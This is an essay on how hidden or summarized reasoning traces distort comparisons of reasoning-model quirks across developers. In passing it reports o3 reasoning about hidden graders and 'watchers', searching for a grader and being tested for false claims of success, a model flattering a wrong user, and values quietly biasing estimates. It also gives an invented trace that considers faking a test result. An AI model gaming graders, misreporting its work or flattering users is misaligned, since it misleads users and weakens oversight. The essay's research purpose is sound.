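# Hidden and summarized reasoning as a confound in comparing the quirks of different developers' AI models

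## What is a reasoning quirk, and what is a difference between developers supposed to show?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes working text before it gives an answer. OpenAI released o1, the first prominent example, in 2024. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, followed with R1 in January 2025, and Google, Anthropic and others now offer reasoning models too. Researchers call the working text a reasoning trace, or a chain of thought. People who read many traces have noticed habits that seem to serve no purpose, such as odd vocabulary, sudden switches of language and remarks about being tested. Some of these habits seem to belong to particular developers' models, and readers have taken the differences as clues to how each developer trains its models. But some developers show outsiders the trace as the model wrote it, while others show a rewritten version or nothing at all. A habit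 can therefore look unique to one developer's models only because that developer shows more of the trace.

### How a model comes to write a trace

Training begins with pretraining, in which a developer adjusts a neural network until it is good at predicting how a text continues. The network handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek made R1, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025). A pretrained model can plausibly continue almost any text, including a half-finished calculation or someone's hurried notes.

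Next, the developer trains the model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts each of a set of problems several times, the developer scores the attempts, and training makes whatever the model wrote in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The choice of what to score and how to score it is called the reward design. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek's reward design in unusual detail. For R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, the score had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer and one for placing the working between a pair of markers before the answer. The style and readability of the working did not affect the score.

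R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question. Writing *r*ᵢ for the reward of attempt *i*, DeepSeek computed an "advantage" for each attempt:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Training then made attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, all 16 follow the format, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean for correctness is 0.25. Each correct attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Over the course of training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew longer, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common, although DeepSeek had not rewarded the word.

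The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so it does not separate the step that solved the problem from a habit that happened to accompany it. If the successful attempts happen to contain a stutter, the stutter becomes more likely too. In *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, 1a3orn (2025) compares this to an athlete who wins some important games in red socks and then wears them to every important game. This is a hypothesis, one of six possible causes that 1a3orn lists for strange traces (others include gradual drift and a more efficient private language), but it shows how a useless habit could take hold without anyone asking for it.

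The finished model writes its trace and its answer as one stream of text. The blog post *What Is Reasoning* stresses that the trace is just scratch work the model has learned to put between markers, and that software looks for the markers and sends the text between them somewhere else. The developer can therefore choose what the user receives.

- The **raw trace** is the trace exactly as the model wrote it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters the developer has published, can read it.
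- A **summary** is a rewritten and usually shorter version, which the user gets in place of the raw trace. The summarizer is the model or process that produces it. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of technical documentation, the summarizer for its Claude models is a different model from the one the user addressed.
- An **omitted trace** is one of which the user receives no readable text. The model still wrote it, and in Anthropic's case the user still pays for it.

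An observer's type of access is whichever of these the observer had: the raw trace, a summary, or only the model's answers and actions.

### Quirks of wording, content and action

A quirk is a recurring habit of a model that its task does not call for. Quirks of *wording* concern the language of the trace. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) gives one of the clearest examples. While working out how many products a chemical reaction could yield, R1 wrote that "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2". Milder cases are more common. *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, an online essay, describes DeepSeek's V3.2 model working through puzzles about the order of events. The model writes roughly complete sentences early in a trace, but later it drops verbs and spaces and occasionally puts a Chinese phrase such as 至少 ("is at least") in an English line.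 OpenAI's o3 uses its own odd vocabulary.

It is sometimes unclear whether such text is useful for a task. Jose cut the traces of QwQ, a model from the Chinese developer Alibaba, at the point where they became illegible and made the model answer from what was left. Wrong answers rose by 36%. Yet when Jose sampled each question 100 times, the correlation between a trace's legibility and whether its answer was right was near zero (0.061). So the garbled text seems to help the model, but legible traces did about as well, which is probably enough to count the garbled text as a quirk.

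Quirks of *content* concern what the trace is about. For example, a model may reason in perfectly good English about who is grading its work. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, on OpenAI's research blog, studied versions of o3 from before its safety training. In one test, the model answers a survey in private and must then give a copy of its answers to a review board. Its trace includes the worry that "there might be some 'hidden evaluation' that compares answers". They call this "metagaming", meaning reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario. A narrower habit is remarking that the task looks like a test of alignment (roughly, of whether the model behaves as its developers intend). Such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples on alignment tests over one stretch of reinforcement learning.

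Quirks of *action* are things the model does, and the best-known is cheating. The same researchers gave o3 an impossible programming task to see whether it would hand in work with a false claim of success. Odd tool use is another example. *What Is Reasoning* reports that older models, with reasoning switched off, have typed their thoughts into a command-line tool and discarded the output. Anthropic warns that its Claude Opus 5, also with reasoning off, occasionally writes a tool call as plain text in its answer.

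The distinction matters because evidence of each kind of quirk appears in a different place. A quirk of wording exists only in the exact words. A quirk of content could in principle survive a paraphrase, and a quirk of action leaves evidence outside the trace. Some habits appear in both the reasoning and the actions. As o3's training went on, for example, the model wrote more about "reward", and it also searched its working environment for a grader it assumed was there. An observer without the trace would see the search but not the reasoning that led to it.

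### From a catalogue to a cause

In the comments under 1a3orn's essay, the researcher Owain Evans asked whether any models besides OpenAI's had weird traces and, if not, why not. The second question is more interesting, but developers mostly keep their training methods secret. Marjanović and colleagues could describe R1's training but found the details unknown for o1, Claude 3.7 and Google's Gemini 2.5. A catalogue of quirks by developer seems to offer a way to infer something about training without those details. If a quirk appears at every developer, the natural explanation is something they all do, either pretraining on human text or reinforcement learning itself. A quirk found at only one developer presumably comes from something that developer does differently, and reward design is the explanation usually suspected.

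Jose argues in the first of these ways. He gave hard science questions to 14 models, ten of them reasoning models, and every reasoning model outside the Claude family sometimes produced illegible traces. DeepSeek-V3, which had not gone through the same reinforcement learning as R1, almost never did. Jose concluded that reinforcement learning was the likely cause. The comparison within DeepSeek supports this conclusion better than the comparison across developers, because six of the ten reasoning models were Claude models and the other four came from two companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba. A commenter under *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, who had looked at hundreds of traces from open-weight models, reported not having reproduced the result.

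Language mixing at DeepSeek best illustrates the other half of the inference, because DeepSeek disclosed both the quirk and its response. R1-Zero sometimes combined English and Chinese in a single trace. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this to the base model, whose pretraining text was mainly in those two languages, and R1-Zero's reward did not favor keeping to one of them. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the trace that belong to the target language, so a 1,000-word trace with 50 words in the wrong language would earn 0.95. The change made traces easier to read but slightly reduced performance. Reward design can clearly alter a quirk, but here it suppressed one, so when two developers' models differ, the developer with the tidier traces may be the one that did something unusual.

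Even with a perfect view of every model, inferring causes from patterns would sometimes be uncertain, because reward design is not the only thing that varies. Before R1's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek also trained it on thousands of example traces in a conversational style, and such examples could shape a model's habits as much as any reward. Several developers may also have chosen the same reward, such as a penalty on long traces. DeepSeek used such a penalty, which would readily explain the clipped style of its V3.2, but *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* argues against this explanation because some of the model's abbreviations save no tokens. "Dog" takes one token and "Dg" takes two, and a passage of 92 tokens in shorthand took 89 with the words written out. In another trace, from a model the essay does not identify, the last character of 也不知道 is replaced by 到, which has the same pronunciation.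 People make this mistake when they type Chinese by sound, and since language models do not type, the model most likely learned it from human text. These examples suggest that these quirks come from pretraining, but there are only a handful of them.

### The premise about noticing

Inferring a difference between developers from a gap in the catalogue assumes that a quirk present at every developer would have been noticed at every developer. People seldom state this assumption. One exception is a contributor to the forum thread *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3 when reasoning?*, who suggests that Claude's traces look natural because they are usually much shorter than those of models like o3 and because Anthropic's earlier training put some pressure on how traces read. The contributor makes both explanations conditional on those traces usually being fully exposed. Another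 exception is Nathan Helm-Burger, who replied to Evans's question that he suspected Anthropic rewards legible traces, then added that Anthropic might instead be showing edited ones.

Suppose developers A and B each sell a reasoning model that slips Chinese words into 10 of every 100 English traces. A publishes raw traces, while B publishes summaries that are always in clean English. A reader who goes through 100 traces from each developer finds ten cases at A and none at B, and concludes that A's reward design has a flaw that B's avoids. Then B releases its raw traces, and the reader finds ten cases there too. Although neither model has changed, the sensible conclusion is now that the quirk comes from something the two have in common, perhaps bilingual pretraining text.

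| What is true | Cases found with A's raw traces and B's summaries | Cases found with raw traces from both |
|---|---|---|
| Both models mix languages | A: 10, B: 0 | A: 10, B: 10 |
| Only A's model mixes languages | A: 10, B: 0 | A: 10, B: 0 |

The middle column is the same in both rows, so a reader cannot tell from it which row is true. More traces of the same sort would not help.

Readers can also miss a quirk that is visible in the traces. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had the raw traces and still needed extensive manual review to spot that o3 was using words like "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be overseeing it. Some habits are also rare in ordinary use. In a sample of ChatGPT traffic, they confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of the model's turns, so a reader would have to go through more than 3,000 turns to expect a single case. Outsiders are unlikely to put equal effort into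 studying each developer's models. Marjanović and colleagues say that OpenAI's decision to withhold o1's traces kept the wider research community from studying its reasoning more deeply, and that R1's open traces made their own study possible.

The same record of metagaming can lead people to opposite conclusions. Someone who knows of it only from OpenAI's publications might list it as an OpenAI quirk and look for the cause in OpenAI's rewards. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, who could follow the habit across stages of o3's training, suspect that large amounts of reinforcement learning might favor it in any sufficiently capable model. Data from one developer cannot settle which explanation is right, and the lack of reports from other developers counts against the general explanation only if somebody was in a position to find the habit in those developers' models.

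## What can outsiders see of each developer's reasoning?

Anyone can read the raw reasoning traces of DeepSeek's models, but ordinary customers cannot read those of the main models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. All three offer summaries, and their newest models return no reasoning text unless the customer asks. Google and Anthropic were more open in early 2025, and some common impressions of how their models reason probably date from then.

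What a customer sees also depends on whether they use a chat application or an API (application programming interface). A chat application such as ChatGPT displays whatever its designers choose, while an API sends the model's output to the customer's own software. Researchers who collect traces in bulk normally use an API, so the API's rules matter most for a catalogue of quirks.

### OpenAI: hidden from the start

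*Learning to reason with LLMs*, the post that introduced o1 on September 12, 2024, gives OpenAI's reasons for hiding raw traces. The main one concerned monitoring, since OpenAI hoped to read the traces for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating the user. This would work only if the model could write freely, so OpenAI said it could not train the trace to comply with its policies or to please users. A trace without that training might contain things OpenAI did not want users to see, so it decided to show them a summary. The post also lists user experience and competitive advantage as reasons, without elaborating.

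If OpenAI has kept to this policy, it has been hiding traces that it deliberately left untidy. The same post does include o1-preview's reasoning on several hard problems, but OpenAI chose these examples.

When OpenAI launched o1, ChatGPT users saw a summary of the model's reasoning and API customers saw no reasoning text. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) took OpenAI's mention of "competitive advantage" to mean that it did not want rivals to train their models on o1's reasoning. Willison disliked the decision to hide the reasoning because developers would pay for reasoning tokens without seeing how the model had handled their prompts.

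API customers can now get summaries too, but only if they request them, according to the June 2026 version of OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*. Some models offer a "concise" version and others a "detailed" one, and customers may have to verify their organization before using summaries with the latest models. Requested summaries can still come back empty. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, one customer reported an o3 response from August 2025 with 12 empty summaries. A blank summary is therefore weak evidence that the model did little reasoning.

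The raw reasoning text was still unavailable in November 2026, when OpenAI updated the guide to cover GPT-6.2 Astra. Some models can now reuse their reasoning from earlier in a conversation, but the customer's software passes it back and forth in a form the customer cannot read.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models are the exception because they are open-weight, so whoever runs them gets the raw trace. OpenAI says in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* that this access is meant for analysis and safety research. It says people who build products on gpt-oss should not show the raw trace to their own users, because it might contain harmful material or reveal instructions that the builder wanted to keep private. OpenAI recommends showing a summary instead, as it does in ChatGPT, where the summarizer also blocks harmful content. OpenAI has shared raw traces from its hosted models only with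 a few selected evaluators.

### Google: raw until May 2025

AI Studio, Google's website for developers to try out its models, used to display Gemini's raw traces. Google replaced them with summaries in May 2025, during its annual I/O conference. A Google employee confirmed the change in a forum thread titled *Massive Regression*, where dozens of users had complained. Google's API had not returned any reasoning text before, but it began returning summaries on the day AI Studio switched to them.

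Some of the complaints describe losing material that would be useful to someone cataloguing quirks. One user wrote that the summaries hid remarks they had valued, in which Gemini noted that the user was clearly wrong and then decided to stay polite and offer praise anyway. Another reported that the reasoning text often disappeared altogether in Chinese conversations. These are individual reports from annoyed customers, but they suggest that the change removed evidence of quirks as well as shortening the text.

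Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, called the change "purely cosmetic", VentureBeat reported. Kilpatrick said that very few people read the traces in the Gemini app and that hiding them there made the design cleaner. Kilpatrick conceded that developers had a better case for seeing raw traces, and said Google could explore restoring them in AI Studio. A year later, the API still returned only summaries. *Gemini thinking*, Google's June 2026 documentation for the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series, says that customers must turn on even the summaries. Customers must also turn them on in a newer Google interface, which returns only the final output by default, according to the Japanese guide *Gemini が考えています* ("Gemini is thinking").

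One forum user suspected that Google's main aim was to prevent distillation, training a smaller or cheaper model to imitate a stronger one, here by copying its traces. VentureBeat called hidden traces a competitive moat for the same reason, citing Arizona State University AI professor Subbarao Kambhampati on how rivals could use raw traces this way. Kambhampati also offered what he called a cynical explanation for OpenAI's original decision: the company may have realized people would notice how incoherent the raw text was.

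Kambhampati offered no evidence for this, and OpenAI gave other reasons. But if it is even partly true, a catalogue would be missing data, and the traces it could include would be unusually tidy, because the developers whose models write the strangest traces would have the most reason to hide them. Hiding traces to prevent distillation would not have this effect, since a company might want to protect a lucid trace even more than a garbled one.

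### Anthropic: from raw traces to none by default

Anthropic began with the opposite policy, making the model's reasoning visible "in raw form" when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 24, 2025. *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) gives Anthropic's three reasons: users could check the model's answers more easily, researchers could look for contradictions between what the model thought and what it told people, and the reasoning was interesting to read. Anthropic had not applied its usual character training to the reasoning, so it warned users that it might sound more detached than Claude's answers.

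Anthropic made an exception for potentially dangerous material, for example about weapons or cyberattacks. It would encrypt that part of a trace and display a notice in its place, which it expected to do rarely. It also worried that people could use visible reasoning to work out how to get past the model's safeguards, and that this risk would grow as models became more capable. For these reasons it called the feature a research preview and said it would weigh the pros and cons again for later releases.

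Anthropic changed the policy three months later, with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. How much it changed is hard to establish because two of Anthropic's documents give different impressions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the two models, explains that a smaller model summarizes the longer traces. Only about 5% of traces were long enough to be summarized, and Anthropic showed the rest in full. But in its API documentation from October 2025, Anthropic simply states that Claude 4 models return a summary of the full reasoning.

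Most likely, the summarizer started only when a trace passed a certain length. Anthropic described the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 as working this way, with raw text up to some point and a summary after it. The October documentation also describes the first few lines of the output as "more verbose", which fits. If so, users saw the full raw text of a short trace, but only the start of a long one, followed by a summary of the rest. The API documentation would then describe the process applied to every trace, and the system card would report how often that process changed the text.

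In its November 2026 documentation, Anthropic states that users never see the raw trace, and it makes no exception for short traces from the older models it still lists. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic changed the process between the two documents, having warned in 2025 that summarization might change, or described the same process more loosely in one of them.

Even if the 5% figure is right, it can mislead because it is a share of traces, not of text. Suppose that 95 traces have 300 tokens each and five have 10,000 each. The short traces total 28,500 tokens and the long ones 50,000, so the 5% of traces that reach the summarizer contain 64% of the text. A reader would also expect to find quirks of wording especially in the long traces. DeepSeek's V3.2, for instance, writes fairly normal sentences at the start of a trace, but its writing degenerates later. If Claude 4 did the same,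 its users would have seen the normal opening in raw form and a summary of the rest.

For a while, customers with a special need could get full reasoning traces. The system card mentions a Developer Mode that included them, and by October 2025 Anthropic was asking people who needed them, in what it called rare cases, to contact its sales team. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still returned its full reasoning then, so API customers could read its raw traces for at least eight months.

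Anthropic has since become stricter. By November 2026 no display setting returned the raw trace of any Claude model. Models up to Claude Opus 4.6 return a summary by default when reasoning is on, and their output still includes the fuller opening lines. Claude Opus 4.7 and later models omit the text unless the customer requests a summary. Claude Mythos Preview has the same default, but it summarizes from the first token, so its output lacks the fuller opening. Several of the newest models may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer, and the API labels such a refusal "reasoning_extraction".

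Anthropic says it summarizes reasoning to prevent misuse. The benefit it gives for omitting the reasoning text is that the answer can start to arrive sooner, since the server does not have to send the reasoning first.

### DeepSeek, Alibaba and other open-weight developers

DeepSeek has had the simplest policy, which is to show customers its models' reasoning. In its 2025 documentation, a copy of which is hosted by the software company Apidog, DeepSeek told customers that they could "view, display, and distill" its model's reasoning, inviting the copying that OpenAI and Google are thought to fear. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, from August 2026, describes the same arrangement for V4, with reasoning on by default and the API returning the trace in a field next to the answer. The Chinese version of the guide, which covers the newer deepseek-flash, also describes the trace being returned in that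 field. DeepSeek has also published the weights of models such as R1, so people can run a copy themselves and check that DeepSeek's own service is not editing the reasoning.

Alibaba needs two entries because only some of its Qwen models are open-weight. People can run those models themselves or use a company that hosts them, such as Google. In *Qwen3-Next-80B Thinking*, Google Cloud advertises the Alibaba model's "visible, step-by-step reasoning process", although Google shows its customers only summaries of Gemini's reasoning.

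Alibaba has kept the weights of its best Qwen models closed since late 2025, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. But the API for its closed models appears to return reasoning text. Alibaba Cloud's *Deep thinking* describes models that output their reasoning steps before the answer. Its sample code for the closed Qwen-Plus stores these steps under a comment that translates as "complete thinking process".

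That comment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sample receives the text in small pieces and joins them, so "complete" may mean only that all the pieces have arrived. Nobody outside Alibaba has the weights, so outsiders can't run their own copy of the model and compare its output with this text. Alibaba's newest closed model, Qwen4-Max, uses the same interface in Alibaba Cloud's *Image and video understanding*, so it presumably returns similar text, but it is unclear whether that text is raw.

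Moonshot AI's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM models also have open weights, so outsiders can read their raw traces in the same way. xAI began disclosing less in 2025, when its API returned reasoning text for Grok 3 mini but not for the more capable Grok 4.

### The position in late 2026

The table shows what a customer gets from each developer's API, or from a copy of the model where the weights are open.

| Developer | Model | Reasoning text available | Default setting | Who may see more |
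|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | Summary | No reasoning text | Outside evaluators, by agreement (for earlier models) |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss (open-weight) | Raw trace | Raw trace | Everyone already can |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Summary | No reasoning text | No public option |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | Summary | No reasoning text | No public option |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Summary with fuller opening lines | Summary, once reasoning is on | No public option |
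| DeepSeek | V4 | Raw trace | Raw trace | Everyone already can |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Next-80B Thinking (open-weight) | Raw trace | Raw trace | Everyone already can |
| Alibaba | Qwen-Plus and probably Qwen4-Max (closed) | Reasoning text, possibly raw | Varies by model | Unclear |

The Google row and the OpenAI summary setting are based on documentation from June 2026. The DeepSeek row dates from August and the Anthropic rows from November.

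With default settings, customers using the newest Claude models receive no reasoning text, just like customers of OpenAI and Google. Those who ask for more get a summary from any of the three. People often describe Anthropic as the most open of the closed developers, which was true of its API in early 2025 but is now out of date. Someone who remembers reading Claude's reasoning in full is probably remembering Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a short trace from Claude 4.

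The closed developers do reveal roughly how long the hidden text is. They charge for reasoning tokens, and OpenAI and Google report the number separately. In one of OpenAI's examples, 1,024 of the 1,186 tokens in a response were reasoning. An outsider can therefore find out that a model wrote 20,000 tokens about a simple question, which might itself be a quirk, but can't read any of them.

All three companies also send customers an encrypted version of the reasoning, which the customer's software sends back so that the model can continue its earlier reasoning. Customers may therefore store the whole trace without being able to read it.

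### Different texts under the same label

Researchers can easily mistake a summary for a raw trace. When Anthropic moved from Claude 3.7 to Claude 4, it kept the API's output format the same so that customers could switch models easily. The API returned the old model's raw text and the new model's summaries in a field with the same name, "thinking". A researcher's program for collecting Claude's traces would have kept running after the switch, and only the model's name would distinguish the two kinds of text in the resulting file.

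Services that sell access to many developers' models through one API can obscure which reasoning text is raw. OpenRouter's *Reasoning Tokens* explains that the company puts whatever reasoning text it receives into a single field called "reasoning". It describes this text as a "transparent look" at the model's steps and notes that some models, such as OpenAI's o-series, do not supply any. A researcher could use this field to compare DeepSeek's traces with Claude's without learning that only DeepSeek's were raw.

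The style of the text also doesn't reliably show whether it is raw reasoning or a summary. Anthropic's November 2026 documentation includes an example in which Claude finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The reasoning text begins "Use Euclidean algorithm." and continues with bare lines of arithmetic. Anthropic presents this text as a summary, though it looks like a model's own rough notes.

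Experienced users can also mistake a summary for the full reasoning. In mid-2026 a blogger named McCanna examined the "extended thinking" text in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, and concluded that it was a summary and that the logs on the user's computer contained no readable reasoning. McCanna complained that a tired reader could easily miss the sentence in the documentation that explains this.

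### Outsiders with special access

A few outside organizations have seen reasoning that ordinary customers cannot. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, worked with OpenAI on o3 in 2025 and read its raw traces. The excerpts Apollo published made o3's strange vocabulary widely known. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, received reasoning traces from GPT-5 before OpenAI released the model in August 2025. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report before publication.

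Such access is much better than none, but it differs from reading DeepSeek's traces. The developer decides who gets access, which models they see and, in METR's case, whether they can publish the findings. The evaluators also read traces from their own tests, which they design to provoke deception or measure ability, so they could miss a habit that shows up mainly when someone asks for a recipe or a translation.

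This special access also helps explain why a model's quirks can be well known even when its developer hides its reasoning traces. OpenAI has never routinely shown the public o3's raw reasoning, but people know about o3's "watchers" and its remarks on hidden graders because OpenAI and its partners published them. A catalogue of quirks therefore depends on what each developer lets its staff and partners report, as well as on what it shows customers. Since May 2025, people who want to know whether Gemini has a private vocabulary have had to rely largely on what Google publishes.

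## What does a summary do to a quirk?

Summaries usually drop a reasoning trace's odd wording but keep some of its content. They can also contain habits that the original model does not have. Developers have described parts of the summarization process, but few researchers have compared summaries with raw traces from the same model, so the effect on several kinds of quirk has to be inferred.

### How a trace becomes a summary

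As the model writes its raw trace, the developer's software sends the text to the summarizer with instructions, and the user receives the summarizer's version. According to Anthropic, the reasoning model never receives the summary, so it continues from its own raw text. Anthropic also says that summaries can stream, reaching the user in pieces while the model is still working. The summarizer therefore probably handles one stretch of the trace at a time. If so, it could easily miss a habit that stands out only over thousands of words, such as returning repeatedly to the same worry.

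The summarizer's instructions are not public, and AWS's *Extended thinking* (2026), a guide for people who use Claude through Amazon's cloud service, warns that they are "subject to change". New instructions could alter every summary even if the model stayed the same. Someone who had collected Claude's summaries for several months might then report that Claude's reasoning had changed.

OpenAI described its summarizing step unusually clearly in February 2025, when it began showing more detailed summaries for its o3-mini model. Mezha.Media's *openai will now demonstrate the o3 mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that an extra processing step removes unsafe content from the raw trace, simplifies complex ideas, and lets people who don't speak English read the reasoning in their own language. eWeek's *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process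 Behind Responses* attributes the same account to an OpenAI representative, who added that the raw trace stayed hidden because it is hard to understand. Both reports rely on OpenAI's account, so they show what the step was meant to do but not how well it worked.

OpenAI tested the summarizer for o3 and o4-mini separately for safety and reported a score of 0.95 on a measure of avoiding unsafe content. A summarizer could get a perfect score on that test and still misdescribe the reasoning.

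### An invented example

The trace and summary below are invented. Suppose a model has to repair a program that wrongly rejects February 29 as a date, and its raw trace reads:

> Need fix date check. Lantern fails on Feb 29. Wait. Wait, leap year. 应该 check year first. Could just return the value lantern wants, nobody reads the code? Might be an eval. No. Fix properly. Check year first. Check year first. Good.

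A plausible summary would be:

> **Correcting the leap-year check**
>
> I'm looking at why the program rejects February 29. I thought about returning the expected value directly, but I'd rather fix the cause, so I'll check the year first. This should work nicely!

The summary omits the model's private word for the test program ("lantern"), the Chinese word (which means "should"), the repeated sentence, both uses of "wait" and the suspicion that the task is an evaluation. It keeps the idea of cheating but makes it milder by leaving out that the model wondered whether anyone would read the code. The heading, the complete sentences and the cheerful ending come from the summarizer.

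A different summarizer might have kept the remark about an evaluation and dropped the idea of cheating. Someone who has only the summary can't tell what the summarizer left out or changed.

### The few direct comparisons

Two studies from mid-2026 compare real summaries with raw traces from closed models. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) examined 18 traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each on a different problem from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. They paired each trace with its summary, used language models to find possible discrepancies, and then read every pair themselves. They kept only full traces whose length was within 5% of the length the API reported, but they could not check the wording against the developers' own copies.

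*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a model's values bias its answers without the model disclosing it. In one task, the user asks how many spots all the world's giraffes have and mentions a bet under which the user will donate to a good cause if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold. For closed models, the researchers mostly had to use summaries of the reasoning, but they also examined raw traces from Claude Opus 4.8 on some tasks. The raw traces and the summaries came from separate runs, so the comparison is between two sets of texts, not between each trace and its own summary.

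Researchers can also summarize the traces of an open-weight model themselves. *R3* (2025), a paper on models that grade other models' work, describes having DeepSeek-R1 shorten its own traces, with instructions to remove redundant loops of thought but keep the tone and style. Five people then rated a sample of the shortened traces. Over 84 ratings, the traces averaged 2.8 out of 3 for faithfulness to the original and 2.7 out of 3 for consistency of style.

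Two other studies tested the effects of summaries but didn't count quirks. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, in *Explaining Too Much?*, had 559 people solve reasoning problems with a model's full trace, a summary or just its answer, to see how each affected people's performance. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites an evaluation by Algaba and colleagues of how much summaries and traces help a reader predict whether an answer is correct. The benefit depended heavily on how capable the reader was and whether the reader could see the original question. The benefit for spotting quirks probably depends on the same two factors.

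### Which quirks survive

The table gives the likely effect of a summary on each kind of quirk and the basis for that judgment.

| Quirk | Likely effect of a summary | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Odd or clipped wording | Mostly erased | Inferred, with one documented case |
| Mixed languages | Mostly erased | Inferred from OpenAI's description |
| Repetition | Repeated words erased, repeated decisions sometimes kept | Inferred, with one documented case |
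| Great length | Hidden in the text, but visible in the token count | Measured for Claude |
| Hesitation | Partly kept | Individual cases |
| Stating the answer before working it out | Usually kept | Measured in nine Claude traces |
| Remarks about being tested | Probably often lost | Inferred from a similar kind of aside |
| Plans to cheat | Uncertain, possibly softened | Inferred |

**Odd wording.** A summarizer that is meant to produce readable prose is unlikely to copy a strange word unless it looks like a name or a technical term. If o3 called its overseers "watchers", for instance, a summary might well call them "evaluators". In the clearest documented case, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote clipped notes such as "Need step by step" while working on a problem about pairing letters, and ran "m+n" straight into its value, 821. The summary that Panfilov and colleagues print beside these notes is in fluent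 English.

The R1 experiment shows that a summary can preserve style if the instructions ask for it. But R1 was rewriting its own text, so the summary would naturally have sounded like R1, and the raters weren't looking for rare odd words. OpenAI's stated aim for o3-mini was nearly the opposite of preserving style, since it wanted the reasoning to be easy to read.

**Mixed languages.** OpenAI's translation step would remove most language mixing from what users saw. If o3-mini had put a Chinese phrase into an English trace, an English-speaking user would most likely have read an English sentence. Translation might also lead a Spanish speaker who reads o3-mini's reasoning in Spanish to conclude that the model reasons in the user's language, when its raw trace could be in English. OpenAI described this step for one model in early 2025, and its later summarizers may work differently, but any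 summarizer that writes in a single language would have much the same effect.

Panfilov and colleagues found that, on a set of programming problems, Claude's full traces were about five times as long as its summaries. Repeated sentences are an obvious thing to cut, and the instructions given to R1 explicitly asked for this. An outsider can still tell from the token count that a trace was long, but the count may not distinguish a model that repeats one sentence a thousand times from one that carefully checks a thousand cases.

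A summary can preserve repetition when each round changes something. In one of the giraffe examples from Betley and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 has a reason to keep its estimate below 40 million, because a figure that low would send money to a good cause. The summary shows the estimate falling from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, alongside repeated claims of honesty. A reader could spot this habit from the summary alone. The successive estimates would have been hard to leave out because they were the substance of the reasoning.

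**Hesitation.** The same summary describes Claude as "second-guessing" its estimates. Raw traces from the later Claude Opus 4.8 on this question contain "Hmm" and "Wait", so the summarizer may have turned words like these into statements about doubt. If so, the summary reports the doubt but omits the verbal habit, and counts of "wait" in DeepSeek's raw traces and Claude's summaries would not be comparable.

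Sometimes a summary also leaves out the model's doubt. In its raw trace on a geometry problem, Claude Opus 4.8 half-remembered an area of 225√3/2, put a question mark after it, and then decided to calculate the area properly. The summary gives the area as 225, with no sign of doubt, and two sentences later gives the correct figure of 507√3, which makes Claude look careless.

When users complained about the switch to summaries in 2025, Google acknowledged a similar loss. It replied in *Massive Regression* that the summaries lacked the "depth and nuance" people needed, especially for checking Gemini's assumptions.

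In nine of the 18 Claude traces, the model stated the answer before deriving it, which suggests that it had memorized the problem or guessed. Eight of the nine summaries preserved this. The ninth also opened with the answer, but it changed Claude's "Let me verify by computing" to "Let me set up coordinates". A reader could think Claude got the answer from the calculation, when it was only checking an answer it already had. Nine cases are very few, but they suggest that habits in the order of the main steps survive summarizing much better than habits in word choice.

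Summaries probably lose many of a model's remarks about being tested, because a summarizer can cut a remark like "Might be an eval" without making the rest of the reasoning harder to follow. The closest evidence is about a different kind of aside.

Betley and colleagues had a user ask Claude to choose at random between two leisure activities. Claude's remark that its choice could not be truly random appeared more often in raw traces than in summaries, and they presume that summaries sometimes omit it. If summarizers also sometimes omit remarks about being tested, someone who reads only summaries would think this quirk rarer than it is.

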